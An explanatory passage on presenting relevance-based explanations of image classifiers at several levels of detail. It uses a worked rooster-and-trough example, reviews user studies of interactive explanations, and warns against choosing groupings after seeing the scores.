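Someone explaining a prediction usually doesn't know in advance how large the relevant feature is, so showing several levels of detail is safer than choosing one. In one study Müller reviewed, people who saw a tree of heatmaps were better at predicting which parts of an image affected the model than people who saw a single heatmap. However, Müller warns that researchers often design such comparisons to bring out the strengths of their own new method.

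With pooled relevance scores, a display of several levels can work as follows:

1. Divide the image into a few large groups and each group into smaller parts, with nothing left out. Do this before looking at the scores.
2. Show the large groups first.
3. Print the net, positive and negative totals for every group.
4. Open each group that has a large net total or a large absolute total (the positive scores minus the negative ones).
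5. Use the same colour scale at every level.
6. State how you formed the groups, including the algorithm and its settings.

Suppose the rooster stands in front of a fence. A cat is sitting on the fence, and a feeding trough hangs from it. The output for "rooster" is 10, and the scores pool as in this table, where the indented names are parts of the group above them:

| Group | Positive | Negative | Net | Absolute |
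|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rooster** | 9.0 | −1.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| – Head and comb | 6.0 | −0.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| – Body | 2.4 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| – Feet | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Fence** | 3.5 | −3.3 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| – Trough | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| – Cat | 0.1 | −2.6 | −2.5 | 2.7 |
| – Boards | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Grass** | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| **Sky** | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
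| **Whole image** | 14.9 | −4.9 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

The fence has the smallest net total of the four large groups, so a reader who opened them in order of net total would reach it last. Its absolute total is the second largest, which shows that strong positive and negative scores cancel inside it. Opening the group shows that the trough counts as evidence for a rooster in the network's prediction, so the network may fail on roosters without a trough or misclassify other farm animals as roosters.

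A simple rule is to open a group if its net total is at least a fifth of the output or its absolute total is at least a fifth of the image's absolute total. Here the thresholds are 2.0 and about 4.0, so the rooster and the fence qualify. In a noisy map, absolute totals need to be compared with those of regions that should not matter before the rule is applied.

Colours can mislead because many programs rescale each view to its own strongest score. If the rooster covers 10,000 pixels and the trough 7,000, their average scores are 0.0008 and 0.0004. With rescaling, when the reader opens the fence, the trough could look as dark as the rooster did in the first view, although its relevance is only half as dense. Using a fixed scale across views avoids this. It also helps to colour each region by its average score and print its sum as a number. If regions are coloured by their sums, large ones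 look too important because the sum darkens every pixel. With averages, a region's darkness multiplied by its area is proportional to its sum.

The finer level should appear alongside the coarse one instead of replacing it. In tests of DSEG-LIME on 100 images, the regions highlighted in the first round were enough to preserve the network's prediction for 77. After the second round, which divides the highest-scoring regions further, the number fell to 63. The finer explanations were more specific but left out more of what the prediction depended on. The scores also varied somewhat more between repeated runs because each round of LIME estimates them afresh, a problem that pooled scores don't have.

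For graphs explained by walks, the display also needs a line at each level for the relevance of walks that cross between groups.

### What interaction adds

An on-screen display can let readers open the groups themselves. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of interaction using mock-up explanations for a network that identifies birds. Some of the 24 participants knew a lot about birds or machine learning. One version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. Another linked parts of the explanation to parts of the bird, for example by naming the part under the cursor. A third let people change features of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

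Half of the participants said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the links to the bird's parts. Participants could also edit the bird, but half found the 64 possible combinations of six features, with two options each, overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and reset it before trying the next. Editing did clear up a misunderstanding of the original explanation for six participants.

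Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that people appreciate controls that add to an explanation or simplify it without changing what underlies it. Opening and closing fixed groups is such a control, because the scores stay the same. Redrawing the regions and computing new scores is more like editing the bird, since many things change at once. The researchers also recommend a first view that makes sense to people who never use the controls. For pooled scores, that would be the large groups with their totals.

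Interaction made the explanations more pleasant to use, but participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. The slider changed how much of the explanation was visible, not how finely it was divided, so the study can't show whether people benefit from moving between levels of detail.

### Choosing groups after seeing the scores

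Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep adjusting an interactive explanation until it matches what they already believed. Someone writing a report can do the same by trying different ways of grouping the scores before readers see anything.

The eight smallest regions in the rooster example are three parts of the rooster, three parts of the fence, the grass and the sky, and there are 4,140 ways to sort them into groups. The trough alone has a net score of 2.8, but the group that contains it can score as little as 0.2, if the cat and the boards are also included, or as much as 12.6, if every other region with a positive score is included. An author who wants to show that the network recognises the bird can leave the trough inside the fence and correctly report that the rooster supplies 80% of the output, while one who wants to show that the network is unreliable can separate the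 trough and report, also correctly, that the trough supplies 28%.

Someone can choose the groups based on the result without intending to mislead, for example by trying a grid, then superpixels, then object outlines, and stopping when the picture looks sensible. Since people tend to find object-shaped regions convincing, they are likely to stop at a picture in which the network appears to use the object.

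Fixing the groups in advance removes this choice. The author picks the segmentation algorithm, its settings and the number of levels before computing any scores, or tunes them on images that don't appear in the report. The author also needs to set the rule for opening groups in advance, because it depends on the scores. In the example, a reader can then open or close the rooster and the fence, which gives four views instead of 4,140 groupings. If the author isn't sure which division is best, it is better to name two or three in advance and report results for all of them.

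Groups fixed in advance can still be poorly chosen. If nobody thought of the trough, it may be divided between the fence and the grass, and the fence's large absolute total may be the only hint of a problem. The author should then be free to draw a new region around the trough, as long as the report says that the region was added after seeing the scores. The finding should then be tested on new photographs, with the trough as a group from the start.
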